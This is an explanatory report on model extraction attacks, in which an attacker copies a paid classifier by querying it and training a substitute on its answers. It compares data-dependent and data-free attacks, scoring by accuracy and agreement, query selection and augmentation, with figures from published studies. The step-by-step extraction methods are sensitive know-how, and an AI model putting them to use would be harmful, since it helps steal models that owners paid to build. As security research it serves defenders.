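# Data-dependent and data-free model extraction: what attackers are assumed to know about the victim's data

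## How a model can be copied through its answers

In model extraction, also called model stealing, an attacker copies a machine learning model by sending it inputs and reading its answers, without seeing how it works inside. The attacker collects many inputs with their answers and uses them to train a second model that answers in the same way. Research on extracting models from paid online services goes back to Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues' *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They trained their own models on Amazon's and BigML's commercial platforms, then attacked them as an outsider would. Using between 650 and 4,013 queries, they produced copies that matched the originals on every input they tried.

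Most of the models in this research are classifiers. A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a row of figures from a health record, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its developers collect training data, which consists of examples with the correct class (the label) attached, such as health records with their diagnoses. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output, until the outputs match the labels on most of the examples.

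Training examples and computing cost money, so many owners keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it. A customer sends an input over the internet and receives an answer, while the parameters and training data stay with the owner. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes payment per query as typical. In 2016, Google's minimum price was 50 cents per thousand queries.

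### The extraction loop

The model under attack is the victim model and the copy is the substitute model. (Papers also call them target and surrogate, or teacher and student.) The attacker chooses some inputs, sends them to the victim model and records what comes back. The attacker then trains the substitute model on these pairs, treating the victim's answers as if they were correct labels. Write $V(x)$ for the victim's answer to input $x$ and $S_\theta(x)$ for the answer of a substitute with parameters $\theta$. After $q$ queries, training looks for the $\theta$ that minimises

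$$\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} L\big(V(x_i),\, S_\theta(x_i)\big),$$

where $L$, the loss, is a number that is smallest when the two answers coincide. The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker may send, and so the ceiling on $q$. Money can set it, and so can the owner's monitoring for suspicious traffic.

Copying a model through its answers is ordinary training, except that the victim model labels the examples instead of people. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats the victim as a labelling oracle for an attacker who already has suitable inputs and wants only the labels. Many attacks repeat the querying and training several times. The attacker finds the inputs on which the current substitute model is least certain and queries the victim on those next.

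The attacker does not need to know the victim's architecture. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) argue in *Data-Free Model Extraction* that the attacker needs only general knowledge of which kind of network suits the task, provided the substitute is large enough. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers in *Attackers Can Do Better* and found that most of the methods had worked with a substitute whose architecture differed from the victim's.

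### Hard and soft labels

Services differ in how much they return. A hard label gives only the top class, such as "cat". A soft label gives a probability for every class, such as 0.90 cat, 0.09 dog and 0.01 horse. Jagielski and colleagues list services in between, which return the top class with its score or the scores of the few most likely classes. The most a service returns is the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities.

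A hard label carries little information. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) points out that with $K$ classes it carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, which is about 3.3 bits per query for ten classes. A soft label also shows how the classes relate to each other. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the example of a picture of a BMW. A good classifier gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one many times larger than the probability it gives "carrot", and a second model can learn that ordering from these probabilities.

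They also trained a small network on the soft labels of a large one that recognised handwritten digits, after removing every picture of a 3 from the training data. The small network at first misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. After they raised a single number, the network's built-in tendency to answer "3", it classified 98.6% of them correctly. They chose the size of that correction using the test set, which inflates the figure. Even so, the small network had learned what a 3 looks like almost entirely from the probabilities the large network assigned to pictures of other digits.

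Soft labels are well established as more useful than hard labels for extraction. Oliynyk and colleagues report that every paper in their review that compared the two got better substitutes from probabilities. An owner can withhold the probabilities, but Tramèr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked on hard labels. The attacks reached over 99% agreement for several kinds of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

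### Accuracy and agreement

There are two ways to score a copy. Accuracy is how often the substitute model gives the true answer. Agreement, which most papers call fidelity, is how often it gives the same answer as the victim model, right or wrong. On a test set of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, counting hard labels only,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[S(x_i)=y_i], \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[S(x_i)=V(x_i)],$$

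where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses, and a tester has ten photographs to try it on. The victim model is right about the first eight and wrong about the last two, so its accuracy is 80%. Three attackers each produce a substitute:

| Model | Photos 1–6 | Photos 7–8 | Photos 9–10 | Accuracy | Agreement |
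|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | right | right | wrong | 80% | – |
| Substitute A | right | right | wrong, with the victim's errors | 80% | 100% |
| Substitute B | right | right | right | 100% | 80% |
| Substitute C | right | wrong | right | 80% | 60% |

Substitute B classifies more accurately than A but copies the victim less faithfully. Substitute C has exactly the victim's accuracy but disagrees with it on four photographs out of ten, so a tester who looked only at accuracy could not tell C from A. As Jagielski and colleagues describe, accuracy and faithfulness conflict because a faithful copy of an imperfect victim has to reproduce the errors that an accurate model has to avoid.

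Agreement can differ from accuracy only within limits. If the victim's accuracy is $a$ and the substitute's is $b$, both models are right on at least a share $a+b-1$ of the inputs. They disagree wherever exactly one of them is right, which happens on at least a share $|a-b|$. Agreement therefore lies between $a+b-1$ and $1-|a-b|$. For two models with 80% accuracy, it can be anywhere from 60% to 100%. For two models with 95% accuracy, the range is 90% to 100%, which is why agreement and accuracy tend to be close when the victim is accurate. Jagielski and colleagues tested one victim that classified CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 95.75% accuracy. Their best substitute after 4,000 queries had an accuracy of 93.29% and an agreement of 93.99%.

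Oliynyk and colleagues trained 180 substitutes against each of three victims and found that they reproduced the victim's correct answers much more reliably than its mistakes. This is probably because correct answers follow patterns that any competent model learns, while many mistakes arise by chance in a single training run. High agreement is therefore easier to reach against an accurate victim, and some of it occurs simply because both models are right.

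Which score matters depends on what the copy is for. An attacker who wants to stop paying for queries or to sell a rival service needs accuracy. Agreement is needed when the attacker wants to use the copy to find inputs that fool the victim, such as spam that a filter won't catch, because an input that fools the copy is useless if the victim responds to it differently.

### Which inputs count

Both scores are averages over a test set, so they depend on which samples it contains. Testers normally use samples from the same distribution as the victim's training data. A distribution here means a source of inputs and how often each kind appears, such as all the chest X-rays one hospital takes, with its particular machines, patients and share of pneumonia cases. Two batches from that source contain different images but are statistically similar, so a model trained on one usually works on the other.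 Samples from the victim's source are called in-distribution data, whether or not they were in the training set.

Nearly everything one could send to an image classifier lies outside any such distribution. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if a program picks each of them at random the result looks like television static. The classifier will still return a class for it, having no other kind of answer to give. But nobody built it for static and no customer will send any. Truong and colleagues write this into their definition of the attacker's goal, which is to minimise

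$$\Pr_{x\sim D_V}\big[\arg\max_i V_i(x) \neq \arg\max_i S_i(x)\big],$$

the probability that the top classes differ on an input $x$ from $D_V$, the victim's own domain. Disagreement on static costs the attacker nothing. For a thief that seems the right standard, since the thief's customers will send the same sort of input as the owner's.

How closely a substitute agrees with the victim depends heavily on which inputs are used to measure agreement. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the victim's exact training set of small clothing pictures and trained substitutes on the victim's answers. The substitutes agreed with the victim on about 93% of test pictures but only about 60% of random inputs. Controlling the random choices made during training did not close the gap. Training on the victim's answers left the substitutes' behavior largely unconstrained on inputs unlike those queried.

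Some of that freedom remains inside the victim's own domain. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, copied a classifier that predicts from census records whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. They then generated thousands of slight variants of the copy. Even among variants with high overall agreement, they could find one that gave a different answer from the copy for 8% to 10% of people. They made the variants by randomly switching off parts of a single stolen model, so the result measures how much one copy can vary and is weaker evidence of how far two independently stolen copies would differ. Still, a single agreement figure doesn't show which people receive the changed decisions.

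### Distillation, data recovery and exact recovery

Extraction trains the copy using knowledge distillation, which Hinton and colleagues introduced to reduce the computation needed to run large models. They trained a small model to match the soft labels of a large one. On handwritten digits, their small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after distillation, compared with 67 for the large network. The model's owner normally does the distillation and can reuse the original training data. Hinton and colleagues found that this worked well, though they also allowed for unlabelled data. An extraction attacker applies the same method without the training set, and Truong and colleagues use this difference to distinguish extraction from distillation. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since they note that owners sometimes cannot use the original data either, because it is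 too large or too confidential. Their own attack borrows techniques developed for that situation.

Usage of the word "distillation" has since become looser. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) uses it for rival companies' unauthorised training on the answers of its language model Claude, while acknowledging that AI companies routinely distil their own models. Three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), make the same distinction between legitimate and malicious distillation in a joint advisory about AI companies based in China. The malicious kind is extraction in the sense used here.

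Other attacks target the training data. In model inversion, the attacker searches for the input that maximises the model's probability for a given class. If the classes are people, as in face recognition, the search can produce a recognisable picture of someone whose photographs were in the training set. An attacker can also extract the model first and invert the copy. Tramèr and colleagues did this with a face recognition model that covered 40 people, using about a twentieth of the queries that inverting the victim directly would have taken.

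Other attacks skip training and solve for the victim's parameters, using freely chosen inputs and no natural data. Tramèr and colleagues recovered simple models with $d$ input features from $d+1$ random queries. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) recovered a network of about 100,000 parameters almost exactly from about three million queries, knowing its architecture and seeing its full-precision outputs. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, describe how later work has extended these attacks to deeper networks and to victims that return only hard labels. This report is about copies trained on the victim's answers, which can agree with the victim on a whole test set without sharing its parameters.

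For a trained copy, the choice of inputs matters much more. The attacker can reduce the copy's disagreement with the victim only on the inputs actually sent, but the score measures disagreement on the victim's own data distribution. Jagielski and colleagues thought it natural to assume that an attacker can collect suitable unlabelled data, since an attacker presumably has inputs that need labelling. Truong and colleagues replied that the most valuable models are often those for which such data is hardest to find. Published attacks assume access to anything from the victim's own training set to no real samples at all, and much of what they achieve depends on that assumption.

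## Levels of access to the victim's data

Suppose a company sells access to a classifier for skin lesions. The company trained it on 10,000 close-up photographs from one hospital's skin clinic, and dermatologists labelled each photograph as melanoma, harmless mole or one of five other conditions. A customer uploads a photograph and gets back a diagnosis. The images an attacker can send to this classifier depend on the data the attacker already has, which could range from the clinic's whole collection to nothing.

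The table below divides access to the victim's data into seven levels. $T$ is the training set of inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and $D_V$ is the distribution the inputs came from. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) surveys more than 100 papers and sorts attackers' data into four categories. The last column shows where each level falls among them.

| Level | What the attacker holds | Skin-lesion example | Category in the 2023 survey |
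|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled training set | all of $T$ | The clinic's 10,000 photographs with their diagnoses | Original |
| Part of the training set | a subset of $T$ | 100 of those photographs, printed in a journal article | Original |
| Fresh in-distribution samples | new $x \sim D_V$, no labels | Photographs the same clinic took a year later, without diagnoses | None of its own |
| Same-task data from another source | $x \sim D'$, with $D'$ close to $D_V$ | Lesion photographs from a hospital abroad | Problem domain |
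| Unrelated real data | $x \sim D''$, with $D''$ far from $D_V$ | Holiday pictures | Non-problem domain |
| Summary statistics | means, variances or ranges of $D_V$ | Published averages of patients' age and lesion size | None of its own |
| Generated inputs only | a generator $G$, with $x = G(z)$ for random $z$ | Images that a network makes from random numbers | Artificial |

Extraction is data-dependent if the attacker uses real in-distribution samples, which here means photographs from the clinic. Photographs from the hospital abroad are proxy data, and so are holiday pictures. Extraction is data-free if the attacker collects no real samples and generates every query.

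Some of these levels are hard to tell apart. Oliynyk and colleagues separate same-task from unrelated data using an idea from transfer learning, where a domain consists of a feature space (the numbers that make up an input) and a distribution over it. Same-task data has the same feature space and a similar distribution, while unrelated data has the same format but a rather different distribution. No one has set a threshold for how similar the distributions must be. Photographs of burns show skin under clinic lighting but none of the seven conditions, so one author might call them same-task data and another might call them unrelated.

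Many attacks also mix levels, and they are best classified by the real data they use that is closest to the victim's training set. MAZE, a 2021 attack, normally generates all its queries, but in one variant the attacker trains the generator on a few of the victim's training samples. That variant did better with far fewer queries. It belongs with the attacks in which the attacker holds part of the training set, even though its generator still produces queries.

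The table is ordered roughly from strong knowledge to weak, ending with unrelated real data, which Oliynyk and colleagues consider the weakest kind because anyone can get it. They decline to rank artificial data, whose value depends on whether it is random noise or convincing pictures of lesions. Quantity also matters, so twenty photographs from the training set may well be less useful to an attacker than 50,000 from the hospital abroad.

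### Why summary statistics are a separate level

The summary-statistics level comes from work on tabular data. In *First to Possess His Statistics*, Tasumi, Iwahana and colleagues (2021) pointed out that earlier data-free attacks assumed the attacker knew the range of valid inputs. An attacker knows this range for images because the file format fixes pixel values between 0 and 255, but each column of a table has its own range. For example, if the company also sold a classifier that worked from a row of measurements, an attacker who filled every column with numbers between 0 and 1 would only generate records of babies with lesions less than a millimetre wide.

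The TEMPEST attack fills in the ranges from published figures. For each column, it draws values either from a normal distribution with the published mean and variance or uniformly between the published minimum and maximum. Drawing each column separately loses the relations between columns, so some of the generated rows will combine a child's age with an old person's skin measurements.

In their main tests, Tasumi and colleagues split each dataset, trained the victim on one part and computed the "public" statistics from another. The statistics therefore came from in-distribution samples, not published figures. For categorical columns, they picked values from real rows. These tests gave the attacker somewhat more information than the name of the level suggests, so they also ran a separate medical case study with statistics from outside sources.

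### The attacker as a triple

Data is only part of what an attacker brings. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, define the attacker as a triple

$$(\mathcal{D}_{\text{IND}},\ \mathcal{D}_{\text{OOD}},\ \Pi),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{IND}}$ is the attacker's access to in-distribution data, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{OOD}}$ is whatever other data the attacker can send, and $\Pi$ is the policy for choosing queries from the two. A policy might pick at random or favour inputs on which the substitute is uncertain. For the lesion classifier, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{IND}}$ might be 500 clinic photographs and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{OOD}}$ 20,000 holiday pictures.

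The triple is coarser than the table. It groups lesion photographs from abroad, holiday pictures and generated images together in $\mathcal{D}_{\text{OOD}}$, and it has no obvious place for summary statistics. The triple isolates whether the attacker knows which inputs matter, and Shafran and colleagues use a small geometric example to explain why this knowledge is important.

For example, a victim model might divide a plane along the line $y=\alpha x$ and answer queries for any $x$ from 0 to 100, while customers only send points with $x$ between 20 and 80. If the boundary is the same line all the way across, the attacker only has to find $\alpha$, and any two queries are enough. If the boundary bends outside the customers' range, an attacker who knows that range still needs only $\alpha$, but one who doesn't has to reconstruct the whole boundary. With one bend on each side of the range,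 that takes five numbers and at least six queries. With two bends on each side, it takes nine numbers and at least ten queries.

Unrelated queries are therefore useful to the extent that the victim behaves the same way outside its domain as inside it. Where it doesn't, the attacker has to find inputs from the domain, and random guessing is unlikely to produce them. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random input has a 0.00001% chance of being in-distribution for their CIFAR-10 image classifiers, and a 0.01% chance for a model that judges how two sentences relate.

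The triple also helps explain why published attacks are so hard to compare. Suppose one team copies the lesion classifier using the 500 clinic photographs, the 20,000 holiday pictures and a policy that favours uncertain inputs, and its copy reaches 85% accuracy. Another team has no clinic photographs, chooses at random from 20,000 pictures of fabrics and reaches 70%. The 15-point difference could come from the clinic photographs, the policy or some advantage of holiday pictures over fabrics. The policy might also help only when there are clinic photographs to choose from. Measuring what the clinic photographs contributed would require repeating the first attack without them and changing nothing else. Shafran and colleagues made comparisons of this kind and concluded that in-distribution access matters more than the policy.

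This problem is widespread in the published literature. In their 2025 review of 44 papers, Oliynyk and colleagues give the share that used each kind of data. Their summary differs slightly from the rows of their table, so both appear below, along with the number of papers for which the table lists a method of choosing or reducing queries.

| Attacker's data | Share they state | Papers in their table | Papers with a query-saving method |
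|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 15 (34%) | 7 |
| Same task, other source | 18% | 8 (18%) | 4 |
| Unrelated real data | 49% | 19 (43%) | 14 |
| Artificial | 27% | 14 (32%) | 1 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because nine papers used more than one kind. "Original" includes any paper in which the attacker had even a few training samples.

In these papers, the kind of data and the policy for choosing queries vary together. Most papers that query with unrelated real data also choose their queries carefully, while almost none of those that generate queries do. None of the 14 papers that generate queries also lists real data. If attacks with generated queries seem to need many queries in this literature, part of the reason may be the lack of any method for reducing the number. Oliynyk and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every combination of three kinds of data, five query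 budgets, four ways of choosing queries and three substitute architectures, training 180 substitutes against each victim.

Same-task data is the least studied kind. One review, which covers only images, argues that this is a mistake because everyday photographs are now easy to collect and an attack that uses them is a plausible threat. Photographs of melanomas, however, are much harder to collect than photographs of cats.

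### Picking real inputs and inventing them

The choice between real and invented queries predates model extraction and comes from active learning, in which a program chooses which examples to have labelled so that it needs fewer labels. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes several versions. In pool-based learning, developers first gather a large pool of real unlabelled inputs, and the program picks those whose labels would help most. In the survey's example, which uses 400 artificial points in two clusters, a classifier reached 70% accuracy when trained on 30 randomly chosen labelled points and 90% when the 30 points were chosen near the boundary between the clusters. In query synthesis, the program constructs its own inputs and may request a label for any input the format allows.

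Query synthesis worked badly with human labellers. In 1992, Baum and Lang used it to train a network on handwritten characters, with people supplying the labels. Many of the images the program constructed were hybrids of characters that people couldn't recognise. A victim model returns a class even for such an image. Settles describes work from 1996 and 2006 in which the labeller was already another model and the queries could be either real or invented. That work aimed to turn a large or opaque model into a smaller or more readable one, rather than to steal it.

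Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) applied this theory to attacks in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*. Pool-based learning assumes that the pool comes from the true distribution. An attacker who knows nothing about that distribution can't meet this assumption but can send any input, so they argue that query synthesis is the right description of such an attacker. Any query synthesis algorithm for a class of models is therefore also an extraction attack on that class, with the same number of queries.

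The guarantee that comes with such an algorithm is weaker than it looks, because theorists measure error differently in the two settings. With real samples, they count a substitute's disagreements with the victim on inputs from $D_V$. With invented inputs there is no natural distribution to average over, so for inputs made of zeros and ones they often count disagreements over $U$, which gives every possible input the same chance:

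$$\Pr_{x\sim U}[S(x)\neq V(x)].$$

A substitute can score very well on this measure and still fail on $D_V$. For example, a copy of the lesion classifier could agree with the original on 99.9% of all possible images, nearly all of which are random noise, and disagree on every photograph of a lesion.

In *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, Freund, Seung and colleagues use a guessing game to show how invented queries can go wrong. A program must find a hidden number between 0 and 1, and each query tells it whether some value $x$ lies above or below that number. If the program invents its queries by always choosing the midpoint of the remaining interval, its error after $m$ queries shrinks like $2^{-m}$. With random values of $x$ the error shrinks only like $1/m$, so inventing queries is much better up to this point.

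In a variant with two hidden numbers, each input specifies which number it concerns. A program that queries only the first number still gains one bit per query, the most a yes-or-no answer can carry. But its error levels off, because half of the inputs it will later receive concern the second number, which it never queried.

Their remedy is to draw inputs from the real distribution and query only those on which two candidate models disagree, when both models fit all the answers so far. They proved that the error then falls exponentially with the number of queries, as long as each query yields at least a fixed amount of information on average. The proof assumes noiseless labels and a program that can represent the true rule exactly. They called these assumptions unrealistic for ordinary learning. The assumptions are less unrealistic for extraction, because the labels come from a model that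 usually gives the same answer to the same input, and the attacker can choose a large substitute.

An attacker can thus learn which inputs the victim model will receive from real unlabelled data, such as a pool of undiagnosed photographs from the clinic. Labels alone do not provide this information. A data-free attacker has to infer it from the victim's answers or proceed without it.

### Different meanings of "data-free"

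Authors differ in how they separate data-free attacks from other attacks. Zhao and colleagues treat them as one of three kinds of "data-driven" attack, alongside those that use problem-domain data and those that use non-problem-domain data. They call an attack data-driven if it queries the victim with selected or generated inputs, so the term includes data-free attacks. It excludes methods such as side-channel attacks, which measure things like a computer's power consumption.

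Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, classify attacks as data-based or data-free according to whether the attacker has prior access to the victim's training data. They list Copycat CNN, a 2018 attack that queried its victims with unrelated natural images, as data-based. Access to training data alone wouldn't put it in that category, but a fuller definition in their survey also counts a surrogate dataset as data. Their data-free attacks include one that generates its queries with Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a very large number of real pictures.

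Tasumi and colleagues call TEMPEST data-free because the attacker has no samples from the victim's training set. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks on large models that process graphs, meaning networks of linked items such as papers that cite each other. In its "Training-Data-Free Extraction" attack, the attacker doesn't know which graphs the victim's developers used and queries the victim with other real, public graphs instead. Another attack, "Extraction with Synthetic Graphs", starts from the features of some items in the training graphs and invents the rest, so despite its name it relies on part of the training set.

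Because of these differences, the same attack can have different labels. If someone copies the lesion classifier using photographs from the hospital abroad, Xu and colleagues would call the attack training-data-free, Wang and Luan would call it data-based, and Zhao and colleagues would class it as a problem-domain attack. A figure for "data-free" extraction therefore means little unless the reader knows what the attacker sent.

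### Queries, starting weights and tests

Data can enter an attack in three ways, and the levels above describe only the queries.

An attacker may also start from pre-trained weights, the parameters of a network already trained on other data. In their 2025 experiments, Oliynyk and colleagues started two of their three substitute architectures from networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They did this even in attacks that used only generated queries.

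Finally, attackers need data to test their copies, so they can decide when to stop training and which copy to keep. Measuring accuracy requires true labels, but Oliynyk and colleagues noted in their 2023 survey that measuring agreement with the victim doesn't, because the victim supplies the answers. An attacker can therefore measure agreement on any inputs, though the result is a reliable guide only for inputs of that kind. In the 2025 experiments, attackers whose data was simpler than the victim's tended to overestimate their copies, and those with more complex data tended to underestimate them. The researchers scored the finished copies on 10,000 real CIFAR-10 test images, which an attacker without in-distribution data wouldn't have.

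An attacker might query the lesion classifier only with generated images, start the substitute model from ImageNet weights, and use 200 photographs from the clinic to choose the best copy. Many papers would call this attack data-free, although only its queries are made without real data.

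## Extraction with in-distribution samples

Many papers give the attacker in-distribution samples without explanation. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only a small fraction explicitly stated their assumptions about the attacker. In 17 of the 47, the attacker had data from the victim's distribution in at least some experiments. The assumption is strong, but the researchers consider such attacks useful for testing defences against the worst case.

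### How an attacker might get the samples

An attacker could plausibly get photographs that suit the skin-lesion classifier in several ways. The company might have trained it on a public archive or bought photographs from a supplier that also sells to its competitors, or part of the collection might have leaked. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) adds the attacker's own legitimate queries and compromised logs. A clinic that subscribes to the service has photographs of its own patients, and anyone who steals the server's logs has the pictures that customers sent. A rival company also has lesion photographs, but these are in-distribution only if its patients and cameras resemble those of the victim's clinic.

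Whether an attacker has diagnoses as well as photographs depends on where the photographs came from. A public archive usually includes the diagnoses, so an attacker who downloads it can train a classifier without querying the victim. Queries would then mainly help the attacker imitate the victim's particular behaviour. The subscribing clinic and the log thief may have thousands of photographs without diagnoses, and the victim's labels can stand in for the missing ones.

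Researchers disagree about whether "original data" means the training set itself or any sample from the same distribution. If the owner trains the victim on one half of a dataset and the attacker queries it with the other half, some researchers would count the attacker's half as original data and others would not. *ML-Doctor* (2021) covers both cases, with a "partial" set and a "shadow" set.

The difference matters because a neural network usually classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, so its hard labels for those images are almost the same as the true labels. On fresh samples it makes mistakes at its usual rate, and the attacker's copy can learn some of those mistakes.

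### Labelling a random sample

The simplest attacker picks queries at random. Shafran and colleagues used such an attacker as a baseline, querying a CIFAR-10 classifier only with images from its true training set of 50,000. With 10% of those images, the copy reached 79.21% accuracy. With 50%, it reached 92.09%, within 3.5 points of the victim's 95.54%.

These figures depend on how the attacker trains the copy as well as on the samples. In their 2025 experiments, Oliynyk and colleagues sent 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images to a victim with 93.61% accuracy. With these queries, a small network that started from random weights reached 72.28%, while a larger one that started from ImageNet weights reached 89.11%. The ImageNet weights gave the larger network an advantage because ImageNet includes many animals and vehicles, which are also the subjects of CIFAR-10.

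With 45,000 queries, one of the pre-trained copies reached 96.67% accuracy, higher than the victim's. The copy had better starting weights than the victim, and it probably learned from almost perfect labels because the queries came from the victim's training set.

### Choosing the most informative samples

An attacker with more samples than queries can use active learning to choose which samples to send, which in theory greatly reduces the number of queries needed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the example of a victim that separates two classes with a flat boundary in $d$ dimensions. To bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, a learner that uses random samples needs on the order of $\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ labels, while one that chooses its samples needs about $d\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$, provided the inputs follow a well-behaved distribution. For ten dimensions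 and an error of 1%, that is roughly 4,600 labels versus 46, ignoring constants and smaller terms.

Image classifiers have much more complicated boundaries. Oliynyk and colleagues adapted a method from ActiveThief, a 2020 attack, that works in rounds:

1. The attacker queries the victim with a small random seed set and trains a first substitute on the answers.
2. For the remaining images, the attacker estimates how small a change would make the substitute switch class, and shortlists those that need the smallest change. These lie close to the substitute's decision boundary.
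3. From the shortlist, the attacker picks images that differ from each other and from those already labelled, so as not to pay for near-duplicates.
4. The attacker queries the victim with these images, retrains the substitute from scratch and starts the next round.

In their CIFAR-10 tests, optimised querying (this method or one of two variants that add altered images) raised accuracy from 82.31% to 84.51% with 1,000 queries, and from 92.01% to 93.05% with 10,000. Shafran and colleagues also found modest gains from active learning. But a gain of one point can save many queries. Random selection needed 20,000 queries to reach 93.35%, only 0.3 points more than optimised querying reached with 10,000.

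The attacker needed the same pool of 45,000 images either way. Active learning reduces the number of labels an attacker has to obtain, but someone still has to collect the images it chooses from. Most extraction research with active learning has used other data instead. Only two of the eight such papers in the 2025 review gave the attacker any of the victim's original data. Wang and Luan describe newer selection methods, such as Army of Thieves (2024), in which the attacker trains several substitute models and queries the images on which they disagree.

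### Enlarging a small seed set

An attacker with only a hundred samples has few to choose from but can make altered copies of them. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this against a classifier of handwritten digits that they had trained through MetaMind, an online service that returned only hard labels. They had the victim label a seed set and trained a substitute on it. For each image, they then calculated how changing each pixel would affect the substitute's score for the class the victim had assigned, and shifted every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raised the score. They sent the altered images to the victim for labelling and repeated the process.

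If $Q_r$ is the set of images after $r$ rounds and $S_{V(x)}$ is the substitute's score for the victim's hard label $V(x)$, the next set is

$$Q_{r+1} = Q_r \cup \{\,x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x S_{V(x)}(x)) : x \in Q_r\,\},$$

where the step size $\lambda$ was 0.1 on a scale from black at 0 to white at 1. The set doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. To save queries, the attacker can stop doubling after a few rounds and alter only a fixed number of randomly chosen images. With three doublings and then 400 new images in each of three rounds, the total falls to 2,000.

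A substitute that started from 150 images outside the victim's training set rose from 24.86% to 81.20% accuracy, compared with the victim's 94.97%. Some of the rise probably came from longer training, since ten passes over 150 images is very little and each doubling of the image set adds training steps. Papernot and colleagues also tried starting from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, which are same-task data from another source. That substitute reached 67.00%.

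The attackers wanted the substitute to help them design inputs that would also fool the victim, so its accuracy mattered less. The victim misclassified up to 84.24% of the digits altered to fool the first substitute and 78.72% of those altered to fool the second. In a test on traffic signs, a substitute with 60.12% accuracy was about as useful for this purpose as two with 71.42%.

An attacker with plenty of real samples has less reason to send altered copies, because each copy uses a query that could have gone to a real image. Oliynyk and colleagues tested a related method that spent half of each round's queries on altered copies. When the starting images were generated, the method changed accuracy by −3.6 to +3.0 points compared with sending unaltered images.

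### Learning from samples without labels

Semi-supervised training also uses the samples that the attacker never sends to the victim. Jagielski and colleagues used *MixMatch* (2019), a method designed to reduce the need for labelled data. MixMatch makes several altered versions of each unlabelled image, such as shifted or mirrored ones, and averages the substitute's predictions for them. It then sharpens the average towards a single class and uses the result as a guessed label. According to *Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)* (2023), it next blends labelled and unlabelled images and trains on both, with a separate loss for each kind.

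With 250 queries, MixMatch raised the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.35% to 87.98%, which was better than ordinary training with 4,000 queries. On photographs of house numbers, the copy reached 95.82% with 250 queries, compared with 97.36% for the victim.

This attacker held the victim's entire training set without the labels. The query budget was only 250, but the attack also used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images or 73,257 house-number images. One person could label 250 CIFAR-10 images in about an hour, so the victim's labels seem to have contributed little.

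The table puts the CIFAR-10 results side by side. The networks and training methods differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Attack | Victim's accuracy | 250 queries | 1,000 | 4,000–5,000 | 20,000–25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafran and colleagues, baseline | 95.54% | – | – | 79.21% | 92.09% |
| Oliynyk and colleagues, random starting weights | 93.61% | – | 50.41% | 72.28% | 85.15% |
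| Oliynyk and colleagues, ImageNet weights | 93.61% | – | 82.31% | 89.11% | 93.35% |
| The same with optimised querying | 93.61% | – | 84.51% | 90.22% | 94.61% |
| Jagielski and colleagues, queried images only | 95.75% | 53.35% | 73.47% | 86.51% | – |
| Jagielski and colleagues, MixMatch | 95.75% | 87.98% | 90.63% | 93.29% | – |

### The labelling-oracle argument

Papers on extraction commonly claim or presume that a thief saves the cost of both collecting data and labelling it. Shafran and colleagues concluded that the thief often doesn't. Their argument can be set out as follows:

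1. A thief copies a model in order to spend less than it would cost to build one. The thief still has to train a network, so the main savings can only be in collecting inputs and labelling them.
2. Extraction works well only if the attacker can draw samples from the victim's distribution.
3. An attacker who can do so already has the inputs, and the victim did not supply them.
4. On the same inputs, a copy trained on true labels is about as good as one trained on the victim's answers.
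5. The victim therefore saves the attacker only the cost of labelling. It is a labelling oracle.

The second premise depends on how well attacks work with other kinds of data. The third holds even if the attacker got the samples cheaply from a leak, because the saving then comes from the leak.

For the fourth premise, Shafran and colleagues trained copies on soft labels, hard labels and true labels. The copies learned at similar speeds and reached nearly equal accuracy. If the queries come from the victim's training set, as the baseline attacker's do, the hard and true labels are nearly identical, so their similar results are unsurprising. Fresh samples would be a harder test. A victim with 95.54% accuracy would mislabel about one in 22 of them, which might not reduce the copy's accuracy much, but a victim with 80% accuracy would mislabel one in five.

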